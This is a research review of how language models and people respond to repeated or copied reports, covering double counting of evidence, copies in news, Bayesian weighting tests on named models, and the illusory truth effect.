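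Metales and colleagues also found mixed responses to rewording. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim after three differently worded reports, compared with 76% after three identical ones. The difference is partly reasonable, because identical wording is strong evidence of copying. But different wording doesn't show that the reporters worked independently, so accepting every claim goes too far. When a note explained that the three reports were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell to 36%. Acceptance stayed at 99% for phi4 and 97% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

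### What further copies add

The experiments don't show the steady increase in persuasiveness we would expect if models treated copies as independent reports. Each copy would then add the same amount to the log-odds, and ten copies would be far more persuasive than three.

In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) hid sentences in Wikipedia text of up to 5,000 words. The sentences gave three different answers to one question, such as what the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country, is. Each answer appeared once, twice or five times. No answer had a named source, so this experiment concerns repetition within one document.

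Kurfalı and Östling found that repetition made an answer more likely to be the model's top choice in all eight open-weight models they tested. They report the effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which repetition multiplies an answer's odds of being chosen. Appearing twice multiplied the odds by between 3.33 and 26.42, depending on the model, and appearing five times multiplied them by between 2.34 and 63.05. If the three answers would otherwise be equally likely, at 33% each, multiplying one answer's odds against each rival by 2.34 raises its chance to 54%, and multiplying them by 63.05 raises it to 97%.

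The strength of the effect also depended on where the sentences appeared. The factor of 63.05 came from Llama-3.1-8B when all the sentences were grouped at the beginning of the document. Spreading them evenly through the text reduced it to about 20. More repetition did not always strengthen the effect. In Llama-3.3-70B, the factor fell from 3.63 with two appearances to 2.34 with five, and in Qwen2.5-32B it fell from 10.48 to 8.00.

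This behaviour is harder to call a mistake than following a repeated news report. If one document names the same capital five times and two other capitals once each, a reader might reasonably guess that the other two are slips. Each repetition gives the author another chance to make a typing error, so an answer that appears all five times is probably the one the author meant. The experiment shows that repetition strongly affects which answer a model picks, but it is weaker evidence of double counting than a test in which the prompt names the source of every copy.

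Metales and colleagues found that acceptance can fall as copies accumulate. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of claims after three copies, 55% after five and 44% after ten. The figures for phi4 were 90%, 78% and 50%. Some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit and were counted as rejections, but without those answers its acceptance rate at ten copies was still only 61%. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop. When the researchers placed three copies among seven unrelated reports, making the prompt as long as one with ten copies, phi4 accepted 93% of claims. Llama 3.2 accepted only 40%, so prompt length may account for its decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no comparable fall.

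*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why the effect of copies must level off. The paper studies prompts that ask a question and then repeat a sentence asserting one answer. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, uses a process called attention to combine information from earlier tokens as a weighted average. Extra copies increase the share of the weight that goes to the repeated sentence, but that share can't exceed 100%.

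As a simplified example, suppose each copy of a sentence has a weight of 1 and the rest of the prompt has a total weight of 4. One copy then receives 20% of the weight, three receive 43%, ten receive 71% and a hundred receive 96%. Each copy adds less than the one before, and the output approaches what the model would produce if it used only the repeated sentence.

In a real transformer, the weights also vary with the distance between tokens, and the averaging is repeated over successive layers. Hu and colleagues prove that the effect still levels off. Under their assumptions, which include an unlimited context window, the internal state that determines the model's next token approaches a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. This limit depends on the question, so enough copies will change the model's answer to the repeated one on some questions, but no number of copies will change it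 on others.

Hu and colleagues conclude that repetition does not act as accumulating evidence. This rules out the simplest version of the double-counting view, in which every copy adds the same amount of support. But it doesn't show that models weigh copies correctly, which would mean giving a second copy no weight. A model can go badly wrong long before the effect of repetition levels off, as phi4 did after three copies. Retrieval systems rarely supply hundreds of copies, so their users are mostly exposed to the effect of the first few.

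### Copies in the news

Copies are common in news articles, which models often retrieve. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for nearly identical text at different outlets and found a match for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and would have left out the matches for many articles.

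They also sorted 150 of the matched pairs by cause, using labels drafted by an AI assistant and checking some by hand. News agency stories accounted for 52 pairs, articles shared between papers with the same owner for 40, and other syndicated material for 22. Another 8 came from press releases and 1 from a site that republishes other outlets' articles. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared login pages, standard disclaimers and other boilerplate.

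Such copies could affect what a model learns as well as how it answers. Metales and colleagues simulated a continual learner, a model that keeps training on new information. A second model, the judge, selected the claims the learner should train on. Each false claim arrived in one original report and ten copies. The researchers compared a judge that received all the reports with one that received only one report from each group of detected copies.

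Removing the copies lowered the share of false claims that phi4 approved from 57% to 33%. Across all four judges, approval of false claims fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while approval of true claims fell by no more than 4.2 points on average. The detector missed 8% of copies, so a judge often still received two reports of the same false claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the least, as one would expect from a model that usually accepts a single report.

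Restatements had a similar effect. In another version, the researchers inserted the claims into real news articles and used a detector that could also recognise most rewrites made by a language model. When false claims spread through rewritten articles, phi4 approved 67% of the claims if it received every report and 14% if it received one from each group. Phi4 read only the sentence containing the claim and the outlet's name, so this doesn't fully test how a model would evaluate the articles.

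In this simulation, the copies did most of their harm by making the judge more likely to accept false claims, and they mattered much less once a claim was accepted. When the learner trained on every report, it learned 86% of the false claims about invented people. When it trained on each claim only once, it learned 83%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison used only three runs, and the learner had only 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models might respond differently to repeated training.

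### Invented facts and forced answers

Many of these results come from questions the model had no other basis for answering. Schuster and colleagues warn that models may behave differently when one answer is more believable than the other. Metales and colleagues tested this by including claims that contradicted well-known facts. Three copies raised acceptance of these claims from 6% or 7% to between 16% and 31% in phi4 and the two Gemini models. The models' knowledge from training limited the effect of copies but did not eliminate it.

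The material was also simpler than most search results. Schuster and colleagues used English-language tables to keep writing style from influencing the answers. Naphade used real paragraphs but removed information about their sources and dates. In both studies, the models lacked details that a reader of the original pages might use to recognise a copy, such as a news agency credit or a shared photograph. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show whether the newest ones make the same errors.

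A more important limit is that most of the experiments forced the models to choose an answer. When two equally plausible tables disagree, the best response is often to say that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Schuster and colleagues didn't offer this option in their experiment on repetition, but they did in the one on source preferences. Most models in that experiment still usually chose one of the two answers, though Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B assigned about half the probability to not answering. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* also found that three commercial models tended to express uncertainty when the evidence conflicted.

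Letting models write their own answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kurfalı and Östling found that models almost always gave one answer and rarely mentioned the contradiction. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for texts of about 1,000 and 25,000 words. The prompts in that study asked for only a name, which discouraged the models from mentioning a conflict. Without this instruction, they mentioned contradictions more often but still left most of them out. Models may be able to notice contradictions, since those in Naphade's study detected almost 90% of conflicts when asked directly. But a user who asks an ordinary question might never learn that the sources disagreed, or that the model chose one side because it was repeated.

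Schuster and colleagues also caution that their models answered without reasoning step by step. Naphade did ask a model to reason about the evidence, but only after it had answered, and this changed the probability of "Yes" by less than half a percentage point on average. That tests whether a model will revise an answer it has already given. A model that reasons first could list the reports, look for a shared origin and decide how many to count before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro had some opportunity to do this in the study by Metales and colleagues, but they set its reasoning to the minimum of 128 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

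## The case that models discount copies, and that the error varies by model

Some language models weigh repeated reports almost perfectly when the prompt explains how the reports came about, and others give evidence too little weight. Both findings suggest that double counting is specific to certain models and prompts rather than general to language models, so each system has to be tested for it.

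### Two models that weigh reports correctly

The strongest evidence comes from a November 2026 preprint by Shao and colleagues, which has not yet been peer reviewed. They tested four closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service: Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. The tests used their artificial worlds, in which two sources each issue three reports about a hidden state. Each model received 2,976 worlds, 744 at each of four dependence levels. The researchers also tried several instructions about how to count the reports, but the results below come from prompts without such instructions.

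In one of these prompts, the starting probability is 0.5 and the dependence is 0.3. One source's three reports are all 1, and the other's are 1, 1 and 0. The agreeing source is worth 1.702 independent reports and the split source is worth one, so the correct probability is 0.842. Counting all six reports as independent would give 0.922.

To summarise thousands of answers like this, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to a source. They fitted the model's average answers to the formula

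log-odds of the answer = α × log-odds of the starting probability + log(r / (1 − r)) × (w₃U + w₂S)

U is the number of sources whose three reports are all 1, minus the number whose reports are all 0. S is the number of sources with two 1s and one 0, minus the number with two 0s and one 1. The model therefore weighted a unanimous source as w₃ independent reports and a split source as w₂. Bayes' rule sets α and w₂ to 1 and gives w₃ the values in the first row of the table. The other rows give the fitted w₃ for the four closed models and for two open-weight models that the researchers added as a check.

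| | Dependence 0 | Dependence 0.3 | Dependence 0.6 | Dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.997 | 1.700 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.275 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.908 | 2.640 | 2.177 | 2.914 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.788 | 0.672 | 0.782 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.062 | 2.985 | 2.870 | 3.377 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.541 | 3.228 | 3.188 | 5.512 |

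(The weights at full dependence come from a separate fit, because a source can't contradict itself there. It is safer to compare them with the correct weight than with the other columns.)

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights to within 0.003 at every level. Opus 5.5's individual answers came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 2,974 of the 2,976 worlds, and Sol's did in 2,975. Both models also had the right weights in another 768 worlds where each report was correct with probability 0.70 instead of 0.65.

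The same study tested copies directly. In 240 worlds, the researchers prepared three versions of one report: a new report from the source, an exact copy of an earlier report, and a rewording of that earlier report. On average, the new report should move the answer more than the copy does, by 0.508 times the effect of an independent report at a dependence of 0.3 and by 0.215 times at 0.6. The differences for Opus 5.5 and Sol matched these values to two decimal places. Both models were also right about the worlds that contained only new reports, so they must have given the copies almost no weight. Swapping a copy for a rewording changed their answers by at most 0.0006 of a report, so restatements didn't mislead them either. In the earlier experiment with rewritten web pages, by contrast, restatements flipped more answers than distinct documents did.

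These prompts labeled each line with its source and the identifier of the report it came from, and explained that a copy or rewording adds nothing new. This made the task easier because the models didn't have to detect that two reports were related, the step that people in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments often missed.

Sol's answers also suggest that it treated each prompt as a calculation. At zero dependence, its typical error was smaller than one in a million, which is hard to achieve without applying the formula. The study therefore shows that some models can compute the effect of shared origins when the prompt states the problem in full, but not that they would consider whether three news articles about a battery share an origin.

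### Errors in opposite directions

Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing sources too much weight at every level of dependence. At full dependence, a source's second and third reports add nothing, so the correct weight is 1, but the fitted weight was 2.914. If both sources support the claim and the odds start even, that weight implies a probability of 0.974, when the correct answer is 0.775. This is clear double counting, because the prompt stated that the reports from each source were perfectly correlated.

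However, double counting explains only part of Haiku's error. At zero dependence, where all six reports are independent and double counting is impossible, Haiku still gave agreeing sources 3.908 instead of 3. It therefore overreacted to agreement in general, and proportionally much more when the reports shared an origin.

Haiku gave the exact probability in 418 of the 744 fully dependent worlds. In 330 of the 744, the two sources contradicted each other, so any method that treats the sources equally gives the right answer. Double counting could show only in the other 414 worlds, and Haiku was exactly right in at least 88 of those. Its remaining answers must therefore have overshot by even more than the average weight suggests.

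Haiku was also inconsistent. Shao and colleagues sent 200 prompts to the Claude models twice, through two services. Opus 5.5 gave nearly the same probability both times for 198 of them, while Haiku did so for 102, and in one case its two answers were 0.45 apart. Researchers can't learn much from a single trial about how such a model usually weighs evidence.

GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and often ignored the reports. In a subset of 998 worlds, the starting probability was the right answer in 276, because the evidence cancelled out. Luna gave the starting probability in 541. Overall, its answers moved about 28% as far as the evidence justified.

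Luna's discounting of copies doesn't reflect an ability to spot them, because it discounts independent reports too. It gave three independent reports a combined weight of 0.788 of a report, when they deserved 3. It also gave split sources between 0.16 and 0.24 of a report, when they were worth one. In the battery case, a model like this would give little weight to three articles based on one press release, but it would give almost as little to tests from three separate laboratories.

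Luna's underweighting and Haiku's overweighting nearly cancel in an average. At a dependence of 0.3, the mean weight across the four closed models was 1.679, about 1% below the correct value, although two of the four were far from it. The researchers' main test of the uninstructed answers, which they registered before collecting the data, has a similar weakness. It multiplies and subtracts the weights at two dependence levels:

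D = w₃(0.3) × w₂(0.6) − w₃(0.6) × w₂(0.3)

A model that ignores the stated dependence has a D of 0, and the exact posterior has a D of 0.428. The mean for the four models was 0.259, with a 95% interval from 0.182 to 0.337. Opus 5.5 and Sol account for most of that mean. Each scored 0.431, while the intervals for Haiku and Luna both included zero.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and Google's Gemma 3 27B resembled Haiku. Both gave agreeing sources too much weight at every level of dependence, and at full dependence Gemma gave them more than five times the correct weight. Their prompts had an extra sentence telling them not to show any reasoning, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Still, four of the six models in the study made large errors despite having all the necessary information, and three of those four gave repeated reports too much weight.

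### When a model already has an answer

Models often have some idea of the answer before they read any evidence, and this affects how they respond to repetition. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a message proposes an answer that may differ from the model's own. For example, a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator tool reports 137. The researchers measured the probability of each answer without the message and again with it. Their preprint proposes that the two are related by a simple law:

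log-odds after the message = w × log-odds before it + t

The log-odds compare the proposed answer with a rival. The number t is the amount the message adds in favor of its own answer, and w is how much of its earlier preference the model keeps. Under Bayes' rule the model would keep all of that preference, so w would be 1.

Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models in eight subject areas, over more than ten million trials, and every w they measured was below 1. On arithmetic questions, w ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. For example, suppose a model initially gives 127 nine times the probability of 137, w is 0.4 and t is 2. The log-odds of 137 against 127 start at −2.20. After the calculator's message they are 0.4 × (−2.20) + 2, or 1.12, so the model now gives 137 about three times the probability of 127. If w were 1 and t were still 2, the log-odds would be −0.20, and 127 would still be slightly more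 likely.

In tests where messages arrived in sequence, the effects were sub-additive, meaning that several messages together moved the answer less than the sum of their separate effects. The order of the messages also mattered.

The law may explain why this happens. If it applies to each message, every new message weakens the effect of the ones before it. In the example, a second report of 137 raises the log-odds from 1.12 to 2.45, a third raises them to 2.98, and further reports can never raise them above 3.33. The third report adds only 0.53, whereas a reader who followed Bayes' rule and treated the reports as independent would add 2 each time. Order also matters, because the latest message has its full effect while the effects of earlier ones shrink.

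Sub-additivity alone can't show that a model discounts copies, because the calculation doesn't depend on where the messages came from. The steps shrink in the same way whether three calculators worked separately or one calculator's result was sent three times. A model that followed the law would give copies too much weight, because they deserve none, and could still give independent reports too little. To test for discounting, researchers have to compare copies with the same number of new reports, as Shao and colleagues did.

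The preprint by Kawada and Kellis better supports the claim that the error varies by model. The value of w depended on the combination of model and subject, and models of the same size differed on the same subject. Identical messages improved the answers of weaker models and harmed those of stronger ones. Models also accepted a wrong answer more readily if it was a mistake they tended to make themselves. If that holds, a copied error will do the most damage when it is one the model already tends to make.

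*Copies or Sources?*, another preprint (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), studies repetition among agents. According to Shao and colleagues, it tests models that combine reports from other agents, and compares their answers with an exact Bayesian answer for sensors with independent errors. It includes copies, which should have no effect, and a series of texts ranging from copies to summaries written by a model. The summaries have no exact answer because nobody can calculate how much a summary adds.

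Some prompts in that experiment stated where the reports came from. These statements could reduce the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale, which is 6% to 19% of the weight of one report that is right with probability 0.65. The reduction is small, but the distinct documents were not copies and deserved their full weight. Information about sources can therefore make a model more cautious about everything in the prompt.

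### Why the findings differ

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which weighed the reports correctly, are newer commercial models. They reasoned before answering, were told exactly how the reports depended on each other, and could answer with any probability. The earlier studies mostly used smaller open-weight models, forced choices, and prompts that didn't reveal when evidence had a shared origin. Any of these differences could explain the newer models' accuracy.

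Comparing only the four closed models removes some of these differences, but not all. Shao and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 and Sol with a low level of built-in reasoning, and Haiku and Luna with none. Haiku and Luna are probably also much smaller. The developers don't publish the models' sizes, but the same 14,400 requests cost $80.06 with Opus 5.5, $17.70 with Sol, $1.26 with Haiku and $0.43 with Luna. Price is a rough guide to size, since a model that reasons for longer also costs more. So the two accurate models were the ones that reasoned and, most likely, the larger ones.

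#### Disclosure

An exploratory follow-up by Shao and colleagues helps separate the effect of disclosure. For 998 of the worlds, they removed from the prompt the reliability of the source's reading, the chance that a report flips that reading, and the numerical value of the dependence. The prompt instead described the dependence as "low", "moderate", "high" or "very high". It still gave the source labels, the starting probability and the reliability of a single report.

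| Weight of an agreeing source | Dependence 0.3, numbers given | Dependence 0.3, words only | Dependence 0.6, numbers given | Dependence 0.6, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 1.702 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.700 | 1.857 | 1.274 | 1.358 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.702 | 1.714 | 1.275 | 1.234 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.640 | 2.279 | 2.177 | 2.204 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.672 | 0.303 | 0.782 | 0.273 |

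When the prompt included the numbers, Opus 5.5 and Sol matched the exact posterior in all 998 worlds. Without the numbers, Opus 5.5 matched it in 319 worlds and Sol in 435. The evidence cancelled out in 276 of the 998. The drop is not the models' fault, because the exact posterior depends on the missing numbers.

The average weights are more informative. Opus 5.5's were 9% too high at a dependence of 0.3 and 7% too high at 0.6, and Sol's were within about 3% at both levels, so these two models don't need exact figures to discount related reports sensibly. Haiku's weight was lower at 0.6 than at 0.3 when it had the numbers, but didn't clearly differ when the dependence was described as "moderate" or "high".

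The researchers ran the follow-up after seeing their main results, and they reached the Claude models through a different service than before. A more important weakness is that the prompts still revealed which reports shared a source and that such reports could be wrong together. In the battery case, this would be like telling the model that three articles came from one press release without saying how closely the journalists followed it. Search results often don't reveal that articles share a source.

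Copies and independent reports can look identical, as Bara notes, so no model can match the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Sol if the prompt doesn't reveal which reports are related. Some of the disagreement between the two groups of studies therefore comes from the tests.

But disclosure isn't enough for every model. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, the note about reprints stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting the false claims but barely changed the answers of phi4 and Llama 3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded when the information about origins came in a table instead of a note. All three models received the same prompts, so the difference must come from the models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is both stronger than the other two and the only one that reasoned before answering, so this comparison can't separate the effect of ability from that of reasoning either.

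#### Reasoning and size

The best evidence on the effect of reasoning comes from another follow-up, in which Shao and colleagues gave the models all the numbers but told them not to show their reasoning. This affected Haiku most. Its built-in reasoning was already off, but it had been writing out some working before its answer. With the new instruction, its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and it matched the exact posterior in 75 of 998 worlds, down from 375. Sol, which could still reason internally, remained almost perfect.

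Writing out its working clearly helped Haiku reach exact answers, but Haiku didn't detectably double count more without it. The difference in its average weight for agreeing sources was −0.067 at a dependence of 0.3 and 0.189 at 0.6, and neither was clearly different from zero. The amount of reasoning can't fully explain accuracy either. Haiku wrote slightly more than Sol in the main run (189 tokens against 159) but was far less accurate, so how a model uses its working presumably matters more than how much it writes.

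The effect of model size is harder to judge. Haiku and Luna are both inexpensive models with reasoning off, yet they made opposite errors. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B are similar in size, but Gemma's weight at full dependence was much further from the correct weight than Qwen's. Kawada and Kellis likewise found that the number of parameters did not determine how a model combined a message with its own earlier answer. Size alone is therefore unlikely to determine how a model treats copies, but these results don't show whether a larger model from the same family would do better.

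### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate the effects of model size, reasoning and disclosure by varying all three in the same worlds. They would test a small and a large model from one family, each with reasoning switched on and off, under three levels of disclosure: the full numbers, source labels only, and no information about which reports share a source. All twelve combinations should use the same answer format and run in the same period, so that nothing else changes.

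If the large model double counted with reasoning off, reasoning would probably explain why Opus 5.5 and Sol were accurate. If the small model double counted even with reasoning on, size or training would matter as well. If every combination erred without source labels, the earlier findings would mostly reflect missing information. The causes could also interact. For example, disclosure might help only models that reason, which would fit what Metales and colleagues found. Changing one factor at a time could miss such an interaction.

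The prompts without source labels need a different standard of accuracy, because the exact posterior assumes the reader knows which reports are related. If the prompt included how often each dependence level occurs, the researchers could calculate the best possible answer by averaging over the levels and over the ways the six reports might divide between the two sources.

A further comparison should present some of the reports as short news articles and ask the model to choose between two answers, because a model may apply Bayes' rule only when a prompt looks like a probability problem. This is unlikely to be expensive, since the 57,600 closed-model requests in the study by Shao and colleagues cost $99.45 in total.

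## Whether repetition makes a claim seem truer to a model

Some researchers, including Naphade, have compared the effect of repetition on language models to the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable the second time they encounter it. The comparison suggests a different cause from double counting. A reader who double counts could correct the mistake on learning that the reports share a source, but the illusory truth effect doesn't require the reader to count reports at all.

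### The illusory truth effect in people

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 plausible statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts. Few students would have known whether the statements were true. For example, one said that lithium is the lightest metal, which is true, and another that the capybara is the largest marsupial, which is false. In three sessions, two weeks apart, the students rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false. Some statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each time. Ratings of the repeated statements went up, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same.

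In later experiments, participants usually start by reading a list of statements and doing a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes, days or weeks later, they rate the truth of statements in a second list, which mixes old statements with new ones. The effect is the average rating of the old statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Each statement is old for some participants and new for others, so differences in plausibility between statements cancel out.

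Ye, Attali and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026). After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the average repeated statement would score higher than about 64% of new ones. The effect was only 0.10 standard deviations in studies where participants judged the truth of the statements during the earlier exposure. It reversed when that exposure included a sign that a statement was false, such as an unreliable speaker or a correction.

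Most studies repeat a statement only a few times. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, participants rated the truth of these and new statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times shown a week earlier | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
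|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the first experiment, showing a statement once before the test added 0.51 points, and eight more showings added only 0.42 in total. In the second, one showing added 0.62 and the next 26 added 0.61. The biggest gain therefore came when people saw a statement for the second time, at the test. The two experiments were small, with 51 and 57 participants, and few of the differences between the higher counts were statistically significant. Repetition can also make people trust a claim less. In an earlier study that Hassan and Barber describe, readers of a newspaper interview saw one claim up to seven times, and some trusted it less because they took the repetition as an attempt to persuade them.

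Knowing the truth doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition. In another study that Hassan and Barber cite, repetition raised truth ratings of statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) found in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* that repetition increased belief at every level of plausibility. The measured effect was largest for ambiguous statements, but they attribute this to the way the task measures belief. A person who is almost certain that a statement is false can become a little less certain and still choose the lowest rating. These effects can be small. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, a replication with 296 participants, found that repetition raised the average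 rating of conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 and of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95.

The most common explanation is fluency, the ease with which a person processes information. People find a sentence easier to read the second time, and they treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is often sensible, because ease and truth tend to go together in everyday life. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that it misleads people when the ease comes only from repetition, because they notice the feeling of ease more than its cause. The best support comes from experiments without repetition, in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easier to read or the speaker easier to understand. The effect can also reverse when people learn to associate ease with falsehood.

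### The first test on a language model

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. Each simulated participant was a separate run of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired. Griffin and colleagues wrote 100 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", and asked for ratings from 1 to 6 on truth, interest, importance and sentiment (how sad or cheerful a statement is).

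They used four kinds of rating because a rise in truth ratings alone is ambiguous. Familiarity can make people like something more or consider it more important, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If repetition raises all four ratings equally, the rise in truth ratings may not mean that the claim seems truer.

Each participant first rated 32 statements, each on one of the four scales. The participant then rated another 32, half of which had appeared in the first round. For each scale, Griffin and colleagues compared a statement's average rating when it was new, r, with its average rating after exposure:

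rating after exposure = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

The offset is the rise for a statement that starts in the middle of the scale. The tilt is how much that rise changes for statements that start higher or lower.

When the first rating was on a different scale, the offset for truth was 0.54 for the model and 0.26 for people. The tilt was negative for both, so statements that already seemed true gained less. With the model's tilt of −0.18, a statement that scored 2 when new would score 2.81 after exposure, and one that scored 5 would score 5.27. None of the other three ratings rose significantly for the model or for people. These results are the closest match to the human effect found so far in a language model.

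A second similarity between people and the model may result from how the model was prompted. When participants rated a statement's truth in both rounds, exposure had no effect on people or on the model, which fits the pattern that Ye and colleagues later found across many studies. But the model could not remember the first round, so its prompt for the second round listed its earlier ratings, a list that people did not have. The model could have copied its earlier truth ratings, which would leave the average unchanged.

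The model's ratings also often differed from people's before any repetition. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible truth rating, 6.0, while people gave it 2.0. The effect of exposure varied more between statements for the model than for people. Griffin and colleagues caution that statements by other writers might give different results.

### Repeated posts in a simulated news feed

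Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reused the 100 statements with four newer models. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts each appeared once. The model had to reshare, comment on or ignore every post. In the same conversation, it then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 on one of the four scales.

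Bouleimen and colleagues did this with ten different sets of surrounding posts for every statement and ran each version three times. They tested three of the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Altogether they collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones, after adjusting for differences between statements and between feeds.

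| Rating | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.977 | +1.012 | +0.097 | −0.041 |
| Importance | +0.607 | +1.184 | −0.149 | +0.003 |
| Interest | +0.083 | +0.534 | −0.107 | −0.256 |
| Sentiment | +0.699 | +0.380 | −0.322 | −0.080 |

All the differences are statistically significant except GPT-5-nano's for truth and importance. Temperature made almost no difference.

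Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more, so they classify the result as a mere exposure effect. Llama's truth ratings rose a little while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano did not rate repeated statements as truer, and it rated them as less interesting.

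The GPT-5-nano result shows that the effect isn't universal among language models. The contrast between Gemma and Qwen is weaker, because it depends on where the ratings started. Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted Griffin's formula to their data, with 4 as the midpoint of the scale. At the higher temperature, Gemma's offset was 0.868 for truth and 0.882 for importance, so its truth and importance ratings rose by almost the same amount for statements that started at the midpoint.

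The averages in the table differ because Gemma rated new statements higher for importance (4.52) than for truth (3.78), and high ratings had less room to rise. With those starting points, the formula gives a rise of 0.95 for truth and 0.60 for importance, close to the rises in the main analysis at that temperature. Gemma's truth ratings did rise more than its interest ratings from the same starting point. But on truth and importance, Gemma looks much more like Qwen, whose offsets were 0.910 and 1.003, than you would expect from the labels.

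Gemma also showed no truth effect on the ten statements that expressed opinions, such as "Bob Dylan is not a good singer", but ten statements are too few to be conclusive. According to Ye and colleagues, people do show the effect for statements that nobody can verify.

Another problem is that the model could reshare a statement each time it appeared in the feeds, so by the end of the conversation it might have endorsed a repeated statement several times. It might then rate that statement highly to stay consistent with its earlier responses, whereas it had no earlier responses to the new statements. In the sample conversation that Bouleimen and colleagues print, the model twice reshares the claim that a small number of women see more colours than other people, and then rates it as possibly true. Comparing repeated posts that the model reshared with repeated posts that it ignored would show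 how much resharing affects the ratings.

Acting as social media users may also have affected the models' ratings. A model that has learned from human writing how people respond to repeated claims could reproduce that response when asked to play a person. This would be useful to Bouleimen and colleagues, who want to use the models to simulate social media, but the ratings would be weaker evidence of how the same model answers a question from retrieved documents.

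The number of ratings also makes the study look more precise than it is. Bouleimen and colleagues report that the three runs of each version gave practically identical ratings, so the second and third runs added little information. Repetition, the kind of rating and the choice of model together explained 6.4% of the variation in ratings, while the surrounding posts explained about 25%. A model's response to one repeated post in one feed may therefore differ considerably from the average in the table.

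### One appearance or several

Neither experiment on models shows that a second copy of a claim adds anything to the first. Griffin and colleagues compared statements that had appeared once before with new ones. Bouleimen and colleagues compared posts that had appeared five times with new ones. They also showed the models some posts once, but didn't ask for ratings of those.

This matters because the first appearance can be evidence. If a social media user posts that Death Metal is very popular in Finland, a reader who knows nothing about Finnish music has some reason to believe it, if users are right more often than wrong. The next four appearances of the same post add no further evidence. Some of the rise in Gemma's and Qwen's truth ratings may therefore be a reasonable response to seeing the post once. Hassan and Barber's experiments can separate the effect of the first appearance from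 the effect of repetition, since they compare people who saw a statement once with people who saw it 9 or 27 times.

Even testing a full set of repetition counts would not show why a model's curve matched the human one, because several causes could produce a similar shape. People's truth ratings rise steeply at first and then level off. The effect of attention does the same in the mathematical analysis by Hu and colleagues, which involves no judgement of truth. The correct weight of partly dependent reports also levels off.

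### Fluency without memory

A person who rates a statement a week after reading it has only an imperfect memory of the earlier text, and may find the statement easy to read without knowing why. A model in these experiments has every earlier appearance of the statement in its prompt and can draw on all of them when rating it. The explanation for why repetition makes statements seem truer to people depends on their mistaking the cause of that ease, and the ratings don't show that a model does anything similar.

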